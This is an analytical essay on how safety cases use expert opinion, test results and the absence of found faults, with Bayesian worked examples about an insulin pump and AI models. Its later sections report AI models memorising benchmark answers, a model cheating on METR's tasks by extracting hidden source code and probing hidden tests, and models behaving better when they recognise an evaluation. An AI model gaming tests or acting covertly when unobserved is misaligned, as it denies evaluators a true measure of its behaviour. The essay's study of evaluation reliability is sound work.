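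In a safety argument, the burden of proof falls fairly clearly on the developer. The developer relies on the expert, so the developer should show that this kind of expert is good at this kind of judgement. The philosophers Mizrahi and Seidel offer no figures for hazard analysts or proof assessors. The most useful point in Seidel's reply may be that people should check experts' track records, and Mizrahi agrees with it.

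Mizrahi also has an argument that needs no data. On the backup evidence question, he argues that if the expert has no evidence, we should not believe her, and if she has some, the evidence supports the claim and her opinion is no longer the only reason for it. He makes the same argument about the consistency question. This criticism of the scheme seems too quick, because a reviewer who cannot follow a proof still learns something from a person who can. But it is sound advice for writing a safety case, which should cite the proof and use the expert to explain it.

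A safety argument can also state an expert's opinion with more certainty than the expert expressed. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*, holds that citing an expert's testimony cannot justify being more confident than the expert is. If an analyst says that a hazard list is "probably complete, as far as we can tell", that testimony does not justify the claim "all hazards identified".

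### How much is an expert's word worth?

The scheme's conclusion is that A is plausible, with no indication of how plausible. Lumer (2016), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, attributes this to a missing premise about how often experts in the subject are right, which the inference depends on. Like Wyner, he would turn critical questions into premises, at least those about expertise, trustworthiness and backup evidence. He also finds the consistency question too narrow, since a witness's report could undermine the argument just as well as a rival expert's opinion.

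His replacement adds the premises that an expert's assertions within the subject are true in about *w* per cent of cases and that the listener has no better relevant information. The conclusion is then that A has a probability of *w* per cent.

This makes the weak point visible, but somebody has to supply a value for *w*. Lumer allows an estimate where no frequency exists, and notes that the value will differ between fields such as meteorology and physics. For analysts who declare their hazard lists complete, an estimate is probably all anyone has. An invented figure of 95 per cent would deserve the same suspicion as the leak rate in the Nimrod's safety case.

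In a Bayesian treatment, how much an expert's statement should change the reviewer's belief depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Mizrahi's watch, treated as a yes-or-no source, has a ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, which raises an even chance to 55 per cent.

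*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) recasts the scheme as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, in which the expert's expertise and trustworthiness are central. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was when an expert backed it, and their ratings broadly fitted the model's predictions. These results are evidence about how people weigh expert opinion, but they don't show whether the experts were right.

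A much simpler model of the same kind shows why competence and candour both matter. Suppose a reviewer gives the proof assessor a 0.9 chance of being competent and, independently, a 0.9 chance of being candid. The assessor reports the truth if he is both, and otherwise says "sound" regardless. He therefore always says "sound" about a sound proof and says it about a flawed one with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.3. If the chance that he is candid drops to 0.5, because his employer needs the contract, the ratio falls to about 1.8. It would be only 2 even if he were certain to be competent.

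The same arithmetic answers an objection that Walton raised in 1996 to treating such arguments as probabilistic. He argued that if one expert makes A 90 per cent probable and an equally good one makes not-A 90 per cent probable, the two figures contradict each other. Lumer replies that both statements belong in a single calculation. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratios for A are 9 and 1/9, which multiply to 1, so the two opinions together leave the reviewer's probability for A unchanged.

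### Two experts, one hazard log

Developers often bring in a second expert to strengthen the case. How much this adds depends on where the experts got their information.

Suppose two analysts each declare the hazard list complete, based on the same hazard log. If the list is complete, the log looks complete with probability 0.9. If the list is incomplete, the log still looks complete with probability 0.2, because a missed hazard leaves no trace in it. An analyst says "complete" with probability 0.95 after reading a log that looks complete, and with probability 0.1 after reading one that looks incomplete. The analysts make their reading errors independently.

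The probability that one analyst says "complete" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865 if the list is complete and 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27 if it is not, a ratio of 3.2. For two analysts with the same log, squaring the reading probabilities but not the log's gives 0.813 and 0.189.

| Who says "complete" | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the list is complete, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
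| One analyst | 3.2 | 76% |
| Two analysts, same log | 4.3 | 81% |
| Any number of analysts, same log | At most 4.5 | At most 82% |
| Two analysts, separate and independent logs | 10.3 | 91% |

The second analyst adds a little, because she might have caught a misreading by the first. Further analysts add almost nothing, because their combined judgement cannot be stronger evidence than the log itself, which has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A developer with money for one more expert would do better to pay for a new search by someone who has not seen the log.

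Experts can make the same error even when they don't rely on the same document. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi (2018) argues that experts are prone to the same cognitive biases as novices. Two analysts who trained together and have only worked on pumps may both miss the same possible accident, even if they search separately.

### Calibration, and forecasts about AI

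A reviewer can test an expert's reliability by checking calibration. Experts are well calibrated if about nine in ten of the things to which they give a 90 per cent probability turn out to be true. One way to measure this is to mix in questions whose answers the reviewer knows but the expert does not. Suppose an engineer gives ranges for ten failure rates that the reviewer knows, and is 90 per cent sure of each range. About one of the true values should fall outside its range. If four or more do, the engineer is very probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

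A test of an expert's judgement has to resemble the task the expert will perform. An engineer who is good at estimating how often valves fail may be poor at imagining new ways for them to fail. A fairer test for a hazard analyst would be to identify the hazards in the original design of an older device, provided that years of use have since revealed them and she does not already know the device's history.

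AI safety cases may appeal to expert consensus, as Google DeepMind's does. "Experts agree that this model is not dangerous" could mean that the model failed certain tests, that experts judge it to lack the underlying capability, or that they forecast no one will draw that capability out of it in the next year. Mizrahi's evidence against experts is strongest for forecasts, and Seidel's defence of experts helps least there.

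The direction of the experts' errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a panel tends to underestimate AI systems, and says "this model will not be able to do it" in 95 per cent of the cases where that is true but also in 70 per cent of the cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is less than 1.4, so the panel's verdict raises the probability that the model is incapable from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent. Counting correct answers could hide this entirely, because the panel will usually be right if most models are incapable. The useful figure is how often the panel said "no" about models that later turned out to be capable.

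Agreement within the panel does not correct for this. Fifty experts who have all read the same test results from the same developer are in the same position as the analysts who had one hazard log. A safety case that relies on their consensus would need to show how closely earlier forecasts by similar panels matched what models later did, and what each member knew that the others did not.

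## What do test results show about the system that produced them?

The members of such a panel would mostly reason from test results, as many people do when they argue that a system is safe. Two schemes on Walton's list describe how people get from a test result to a claim about the system.

### Signs and explanations

The simpler of the two is argument from sign. The philosopher J. Anthony Blair discusses it in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998):

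- Premise: A is true in this situation.
- Premise: in situations of this kind, A is generally a sign that B is true.
- Conclusion: B is true in this situation.

It has two critical questions:

- How strong is the correlation between the sign and what it signifies?
- Would some other event account for the sign more reliably?

Walton uses a falling barometer as an example of a sign of a storm. A sailor can use a barometer without knowing anything about air pressure, as long as storms have usually followed when the needle dropped.

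An abductive argument, also called inference to the best explanation, instead starts from some facts and asks what would account for them. Walton's version runs:

- Premise: F is a set of established facts.
- Premise: E is a satisfactory explanation of F.
- Premise: no alternative explanation offered so far is as satisfactory as E.
- Conclusion: E is plausible as a hypothesis.

Its critical questions are:

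- How good is E as an explanation in its own right?
- How much better is E than the alternatives?
- How thorough has the investigation been?
- Would it be better to go on investigating than to draw a conclusion now?

Argument from sign and abductive argument overlap. In a 2001 article, Walton calls argument from sign "clearly abductive", because a passing bear is the best explanation of the tracks in the snow. But argument from sign relies on a known correlation and abduction relies on a comparison of explanations, so they need different evidence. The sailor needs a record of past storms, while the hikers have to consider the pranksters but could do without a record of past tracks.

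Blair also objects that Walton groups different kinds of link between a sign and what it indicates under one scheme. Only a bear leaves bear tracks, but people who aren't worried also bite their nails. A test score is more like nail-biting, because a system can usually get the same score in more than one way.

A new AI model has no record of how its test scores relate to its behaviour in use. A developer who treats a score as a sign of that behaviour has to rely on the correlation seen in earlier models, which may not hold if training has changed, so it is safer to ask what explains the score.

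### Three steps from a score to real use

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets out a stricter form of CAE in which evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", such as how much of a program the tests exercised. That claim then supports one about "something useful", such as the absence of code that can never run.

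They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which suggested armouring the fuselage. The count was correct, but the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that it left out every plane that had been shot down. Engines only seemed to be hit less often because planes hit there tended not to come back, so the engine needed the armour.

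For a safety argument it helps to add a further step, from the property to real use. Each step then has its own critical question:

| Step | Critical question | Insulin pump | AI model that repairs software |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the test record to the result | Did the testers obtain the result correctly? | Did they test the released version, and were the "correct" doses really correct? | Does the scoring program accept every correct repair? |
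| From the result to the property | Could something other than the property explain the result? | Would a program that ignored changes in blood sugar also have passed? | Had the model seen the answers before? |
| From the property to real use | Does the property hold under the conditions of use? | Do wearers' readings vary in ways the tests left out? | Does skill at small repairs extend to large, unfamiliar programs? |

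Yuan and Kelly's questions about testing cover the top and bottom rows fairly well, but their lists have no direct counterpart to the middle row, which comes from the schemes for sign and abduction.

A reviewer needs more than the scores to answer the question in the top row. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers bundle test results with details of the test set, the software version, the equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an answer is right. A checksum on the bundle would reveal any later alteration.

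### How strongly a result supports a claim

The middle step is the hardest to judge, and Bloomfield and Rushby use probability to think about it. They look at confirmation measures, which express how much the evidence E supports the claim C. The probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C | E), is not enough on its own, since it may be high simply because C was already likely without the evidence. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez list eight confirmation measures, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several more.

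The likelihood ratio from the previous section is P(E | C) / P(E | not-C). Suppose a model gets a high score on a set of repair problems, and the claim is that it can repair unfamiliar software. If a score that high has probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure divides the difference between the same two probabilities by their sum, giving (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the evidence is irrelevant.

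Now suppose there is an even chance that the model saw the problems during training, and that a model which saw them gets a high score with probability 0.9 whether or not it has the skill. The probability of a high score without the skill rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. The score itself has not changed, but every measure of its strength falls:

| Measure | Formula | No prior exposure | Even chance of exposure |
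|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Good | Logarithm of the likelihood ratio | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | Difference of the two probabilities / their sum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Keynes | Logarithm of P(C given E) / P(C) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

(The logarithms are base 10, and the last two rows assume a starting probability of 50 per cent.) The probability that the model has the skill rises to 75 per cent without the rival explanation, but only to 60 per cent with it. If it were certain that the model had seen the problems, the ratio would be 1 and the score would provide no evidence of the skill.

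More testing of the same kind would add little, just as extra analysts added little when they all read the same hazard log. If the model saw either all the problems from one source or none of them, high scores on two sets from that source have a combined ratio of only 1.8, and more sets from it can never raise the ratio above 2. Adding a high score on one new set that the model cannot have seen would raise it to 4.5. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that further evidence is most valuable when, given the evidence so far, it would be surprising if the claim were false.

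In an example from the statistician I. J. Good, an apparent confirmation counts against a claim. We know that we live in one of two worlds. One has a hundred black ravens, no white ones and a million other birds, while the other has a thousand black ravens, one white one and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. A black raven is about ten times more likely to turn up in the second world, so picking one is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, which is false in that world.

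Nobody can measure most of these probabilities for a real safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using a numerical score as a rigid test of whether evidence is good enough, and expect most assessors to apply the ideas informally. Perhaps the main benefit is that anyone who estimates P(E | not-C) has to imagine how the result could have occurred if the claim were false. The approach does not seem to be well known. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a case about misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and reports that no more than two of 19 practitioners in a recent study named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

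### Flawed tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a faulty program and a description of the fault, then writes a repair. It passes if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests. Developers widely used the scores to track progress in programming skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning them.

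The first is that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation", so they rejected repairs that worked. Others checked for features that the description left out. The step from record to result failed because the scoring marked correct answers as wrong.

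The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already scored 80.9 per cent, close enough to that limit to question how they did it.

OpenAI's second reason suggests part of the answer. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over as many as 15 turns to see what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair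 or exact details of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to recall its text and solution.

Such recall is hard to explain without prior exposure. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it does not say how many points of a typical score this accounts for. Its conclusion that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability therefore goes somewhat beyond its published figures, though it had good reason to stop relying on the scores. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.

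Remembered answers raise the score and faulty tests lower it, but a reviewer cannot assume that the two effects cancel out. Which fault matters more depends on the safety claim. If a developer argues that a model is good enough to maintain the pump's software, the greater danger is that remembered answers make it look better than it is. Faulty tests matter more when the developer argues that the model is too weak a programmer to do serious harm, because they understate its ability.

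### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

A rival explanation for a test result can remain a problem even after the testers have found it. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 programming tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day.

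The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these runs:

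| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. None of the three rules is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Leaving such runs out avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Even 11.3 hours may be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success.

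How to treat such runs also depends on which property is being assessed. Extracting hidden source code is poor evidence that a model can finish a long programming project but quite good evidence that it can get around restrictions. A reviewer worried about that second ability would want those runs counted as evidence of it, not just scored as failures.

METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer could also ask how OpenAI had checked for cheating when it obtained those scores. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so the detected rate may not carry over to real use either.

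### The best of a bad lot

OpenAI and METR could allow for memorised answers and cheating because they had thought of them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that inference to the best explanation only selects among the explanations somebody has proposed, and these may be a bad lot. Walton retells a story from John Locke that shows how this can happen. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in the Netherlands sometimes became so hard that it would bear an elephant. The king had never seen ice, so he concluded that the ambassador was lying.

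One reply is that people should accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, which is the point of Walton's question about how good E is in its own right. This rules out some weak explanations, but it would not have helped the king, because lying is a good explanation of a strange story and he had no reason to think otherwise.

Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, gave a more ambitious reply in 1993. He argued that anyone who can reliably rank theories can also rank a theory against its own denial, and one of those two must be true. The likelihood ratio makes a similar comparison, since "not-C" covers every way the claim could be false, including ways nobody has imagined. This seems logically right, but the assessor still has to estimate P(E | not-C), and will probably set it too low if they have not thought of the most important explanation.

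A more practical reply is to look for new evidence that rules out many explanations at once. If a model does well on privately written problems that have never left the developer's premises, memory of published answers cannot explain the result, and the reviewer need not work out how those answers might have entered the training data. Private problems would not have solved METR's difficulty, however, because a model can exploit a faulty test environment without having seen the problem before. The testers would have to repair the environment and run the tasks again. While such evidence is being gathered, a reviewer may answer Walton's last question by saying that it is too early to draw a conclusion.

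## When does finding no failure show that there is none?

Safety investigations often find nothing. The pump's testers saw no dose above maxDose in 400 tests, and a team probing an AI model for a dangerous skill may spend weeks without finding it. Anyone who concludes from this that the fault or the skill does not exist is using argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks traditionally class it as a fallacy. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defends it as a common and legitimate kind of argument that people also misuse. His examples of misuse include the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings.

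The version of the scheme in Walton's *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* (2011) comes to this:

- Premise: nobody knows that A is true.
- Premise: if A were true, somebody would know it.
- Conclusion: A is false.

*Argument from Ignorance and Argument from Silence* (Lisanyuk and Khamidov, 2021) sets out Walton's two critical questions for the argument from ignorance: how complete has the search been, and how complete does it need to be to support the argument? The argument's second premise is that the search would have found a fault if there were one. In Walton's view, the fallacy is to skip that premise and go straight from "nobody knows of a fault" to "there is no fault". Developers tend to report that they found no fault and leave the premise unstated, so a reviewer should also ask whether the search would have found one.

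Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, complains that Walton does not say who would know, or why. In Hinton's version, the arguer says that no reliable evidence of A is available, and that we could reasonably expect some if A were true. Lisanyuk and Khamidov divide that expectation into two parts. Suppose we conclude that our neighbour Ivan did not have chickenpox last week, because we would have noticed. This reasoning requires that chickenpox causes a visible rash, and that we saw Ivan last week and can recognise the rash.

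The same division applies to software. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) describes how a faulty program can run correctly until some input triggers the fault. Even then, the wrong value may be too small or too brief to do harm, or later computations may correct it. So a reviewer of the pump needs to know whether the tests would have triggered a fault and whether the testers would have noticed the result.

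### Timetables, picnics and ghosts

Walton's example of a sound argument from ignorance is a railway timetable. If the timetable shows no stop at Hatfield for the 13:00 from London King's Cross to Newcastle, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. Computer scientists call the assumption that a list is complete the closed-world assumption. Hinton objects that someone with a complete list is not ignorant. A person who reads a full list of World Cup winners and does not find Poland has all the evidence and can deduce that Poland never won.

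Hinton seems right about lists that we know to be complete, but safety engineers seldom have one. A railway can list every stop in its timetable because it decides where its trains stop, whereas an analyst compiling a hazard log has to discover the hazards and may miss some.

Completeness also comes in degrees. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine asking the organiser of an office picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that he hasn't said he isn't. This is no evidence that he's coming if nobody has replied yet, but our confidence should grow with the number of replies until everybody has replied and we can conclude that he is. Similarly, the value of a lack of complaints from pump wearers depends on how many wearers would complain. The Nimrod's in-service data had this weakness, because crews may not have reported minor leaks.

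The argument "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a textbook fallacy. The usual diagnosis is that the speaker has illegitimately shifted the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the mistake without explaining it, because a lack of contrary evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe something. They think the ghost argument is weak because we have no good test for detecting ghosts and little prior reason to believe in them. A developer's argument that a pump is safe because "nobody has shown that this pump is unsafe" is similarly weak if nobody has run a test that could have shown it.

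Walton also counts as an argument from ignorance the firing-range rule that if you do not know a gun is unloaded, you should assume it is loaded. Hinton answers that this is prudence, because we infer only that the gun might be loaded and act accordingly. The distinction matters in safety review because a reviewer who rejects a pump for lack of evidence has not claimed that the pump is dangerous and does not have to prove that it is. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* takes a view closer to Walton's, that some arguments from ignorance are good even when the truth might not have come to light. But a developer who says that a fault does not exist is making a claim about the world, and that claim requires the second premise.

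### How much a silent test is worth

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat the textbook examples as weak arguments rather than unsound ones, and use probability to measure how weak they are. Let *h* be the probability of a fault before the test, and *n* the probability that the test reveals the fault if there is one. Engineers might call *n* the test's detection power. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a silent test is

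h(1 − n) / [h(1 − n) + (1 − h)].

| Probability of a fault before the test | After a silent test with n = 0.3 | After a silent test with n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

Both tests would produce the same report, "no fault found", but the weaker one should barely change a reviewer's confidence that there is no fault. Detection power can easily be as low as 0.3, for example if the tests have a 60 per cent chance of triggering the fault and the testers have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the result.

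Repeating a weak test helps if each run has an independent chance of revealing the fault. If the probability of a fault starts at 50 per cent and each run has a 30 per cent chance of revealing it, ten runs that find nothing reduce that probability to about 3 per cent. But suppose every test uses a steady blood sugar level, and there is a 50 per cent chance that any fault would appear only when the level changes quickly. The probability of a fault then never drops below one third, however many tests find nothing.

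The calculation also shows why a single failure is usually more convincing than a single success. For example, a test might reveal 70 per cent of faults and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of sound programs. If a program is initially as likely to be faulty as sound, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to 99 per cent, while no alarm raises the probability that the program is sound to only 77 per cent. Hahn and colleagues show that, with the same even starting odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever a test does better than guessing and is better at passing sound items than at catching faulty ones. They note that many clinical and psychological tests have this property.

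People's intuitions broadly follow this pattern. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and responded both to the number of tests (one or fifty) and to how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. Hahn and colleagues then had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate arguments in short dialogues, on a scale from 0 to 10:

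| What the experimenters varied | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 | 4.27 |
| Listener's prior belief | 4.47 | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the source had by far the largest effect. In a second experiment, 72 students judged arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper archives and a train timetable. The relative strength of positive and negative arguments varied between these settings. Even arguments of the same form as the one about ghosts got an average rating of 3.36, and in the library setting they were rated higher than ordinary negative arguments (6.16 against 4.0).

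These results show that people respond to roughly the right factors, but not that they weigh them correctly. The dialogues covered topics such as public transport and cloning, and the participants were not engineers. If reviewers behave the same way, they may be impressed when a reputable laboratory reports finding no failures, regardless of how likely its tests were to detect one.

A developer can estimate detection power by planting faults. The pump's developer could make 50 copies of the program, put a different fault in each and run the same 400 tests on every copy. If the tests expose 45 of the 50 faults, their estimated power is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97. But the faults somebody thinks of planting may be easier to find than the ones nobody noticed.

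### What 400 clean tests establish

Planting faults shows how good a test is at finding them. The statistical argument from the 400 clean tests instead gives an upper bound on how often the pump fails, without any assumption about its faults. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound after a run of clean tests is close to 3 divided by the number of tests, which here is 0.75 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure means that a program with a failure probability above the bound would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 400 tests. This is not quite the same as a 95 per cent probability that this program is below the bound, although a reviewer who initially considered every failure probability equally likely would reach almost the same figure.

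Tighter bounds quickly become expensive. The last column below assumes a single pump that computes a dose every ten minutes.

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95% on one pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 doses | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 doses | 30,000 | 46,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 doses | 3 million | 4.6 million | 57 years |

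Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough. With a dose every ten minutes, it would allow each wearer about one wrong dose every ten weeks.

In Yuan and Kelly's example of validation testing, the pump works safely through 1,000 hours of trials, and the developer concludes that it is safe. By the same reasoning, if the failure rate is constant, those hours are consistent with one failure for every two weeks the pump is worn. Yuan and Kelly explain their question about statistical significance by saying that testers need a fairly large number of failures to measure reliability accurately. But a safe pump will produce few failures or none, so its developer can only put an upper bound on its failure rate.

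The bound depends on three assumptions: the tests are independent, the testers drew them from real use, and they noticed every failure. Each one affects the result for 400 clean tests:

| Situation | 95% bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.75% |
| Testers notice only half of the wrong doses | 1.5% |
| The tests are really 40 groups of ten near-copies | 7.2% |
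| The tests omit rapid changes in blood sugar, which make up a tenth of real use | 10.7% |

The assumption about real use is the hardest to satisfy. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that the failure rate of software depends on its inputs as well as its faults, and that it can change radically when the pattern of inputs changes. A fault that no input reaches has no effect on reliability, but it can start causing failures if people use the system differently.

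The pump's 400 tests may not be a random sample of ordinary use. Yuan and Kelly present them as verification testing, in which engineers often choose inputs to cover the specification or the branches of the program. Such tests can be better than a random sample at finding faults, because they concentrate on awkward cases, but they do not support a claim about how often the pump will fail in use. A developer who wants both to find faults and to estimate the failure rate needs two sets of tests, or at least a record of which tests came from which method.

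### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems, even three million tests would be far too few. A common target for airliner systems is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this target, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand machines running day and night about 340 years.

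Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered ways around it, such as writing several versions of a program separately and letting them vote, so that the system fails only if most versions fail together. If the versions failed independently, modest evidence about each one would support a very strong claim about the whole system. Butler and Finelli replied that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates, because doing so would take as much testing as testing the original claim directly.

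In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly through Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no view of the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is only about a half. They accepted that other evidence, such as good design practice, can add confidence, but did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

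These arguments limit what testing can show about a system treated as a black box. Bishop and Bloomfield list other ways to argue, such as trying to show that the program has no faults of a certain kind, or that the system will contain an error before it becomes dangerous. The pump's final check against maxDose supports the second kind of argument. If failure-free tests put the rate of wrong computed doses below 1 in 10,000, and the check stops at least 99 per cent of those that are too high, dangerous overdoses occur less than once in a million doses. The 99 per cent figure needs its own evidence, and the 95 per cent confidence in the first figure carries over to the result.

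Assessors can also combine a belief about the program with test results. But Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has a complete set of such opinions. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues addressed this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), with an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest in the way that is worst for the claim.

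Suppose an assessor who has studied the proof about maxDose is 90 per cent sure that the program can never compute an overdose. She has no opinion about how often it fails if she is wrong. The developer wants to claim a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000. The worst case puts her whole remaining 10 per cent just above that limit, because a program that only narrowly misses the target is the hardest for tests to expose. The number of clean tests needed to make her 95 per cent sure of the claim then depends on where she started:

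| Prior confidence that the program never fails | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 51,000 |
| 50% | About 29,000 |
| 90% | About 7,500 |

So a good proof can replace about three-quarters of the testing. However, the assessor must base her 90 per cent figure on something other than the tests, or she will count them twice. The calculation also makes the usual assumptions that the tests are independent and realistic and that nobody overlooks a failure.

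Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao relaxed one of those assumptions in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2023). They included doubt about independence in the calculation and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If successes tend to come in runs, a program with a high failure probability may still pass a long series of tests.

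### Silence from an AI model

An inability argument claims that an AI system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. It normally relies on testers who looked for the capability and did not find it. The detection power of their tests depends first on how hard they tried at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance by supplying suitable instructions, tools, time and extra training.

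Testing a model too few times can hide a capability. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is still 26 per cent. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would probably fail all ten, yet users who made 10,000 attempts in total could expect about a hundred successes. Faulty scoring can also hide a capability. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected working repairs, and when the claim is that a model cannot do a task, each such rejection is missed evidence that it can.

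AI models raise another doubt, because a language model's input may show signs of being a test, and the model's behaviour can depend on those signs. This doubt does not arise for the pump, whose program computes the same dose from the same readings whether a tester or a patient is holding it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has since become more common for models to distinguish the two.

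A model's ability to recognise a test matters mainly if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it.

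Some of the improvement may therefore be a response to the tests. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but acts covertly in 2 per cent of all other situations, including real use. Testers would measure a rate of 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

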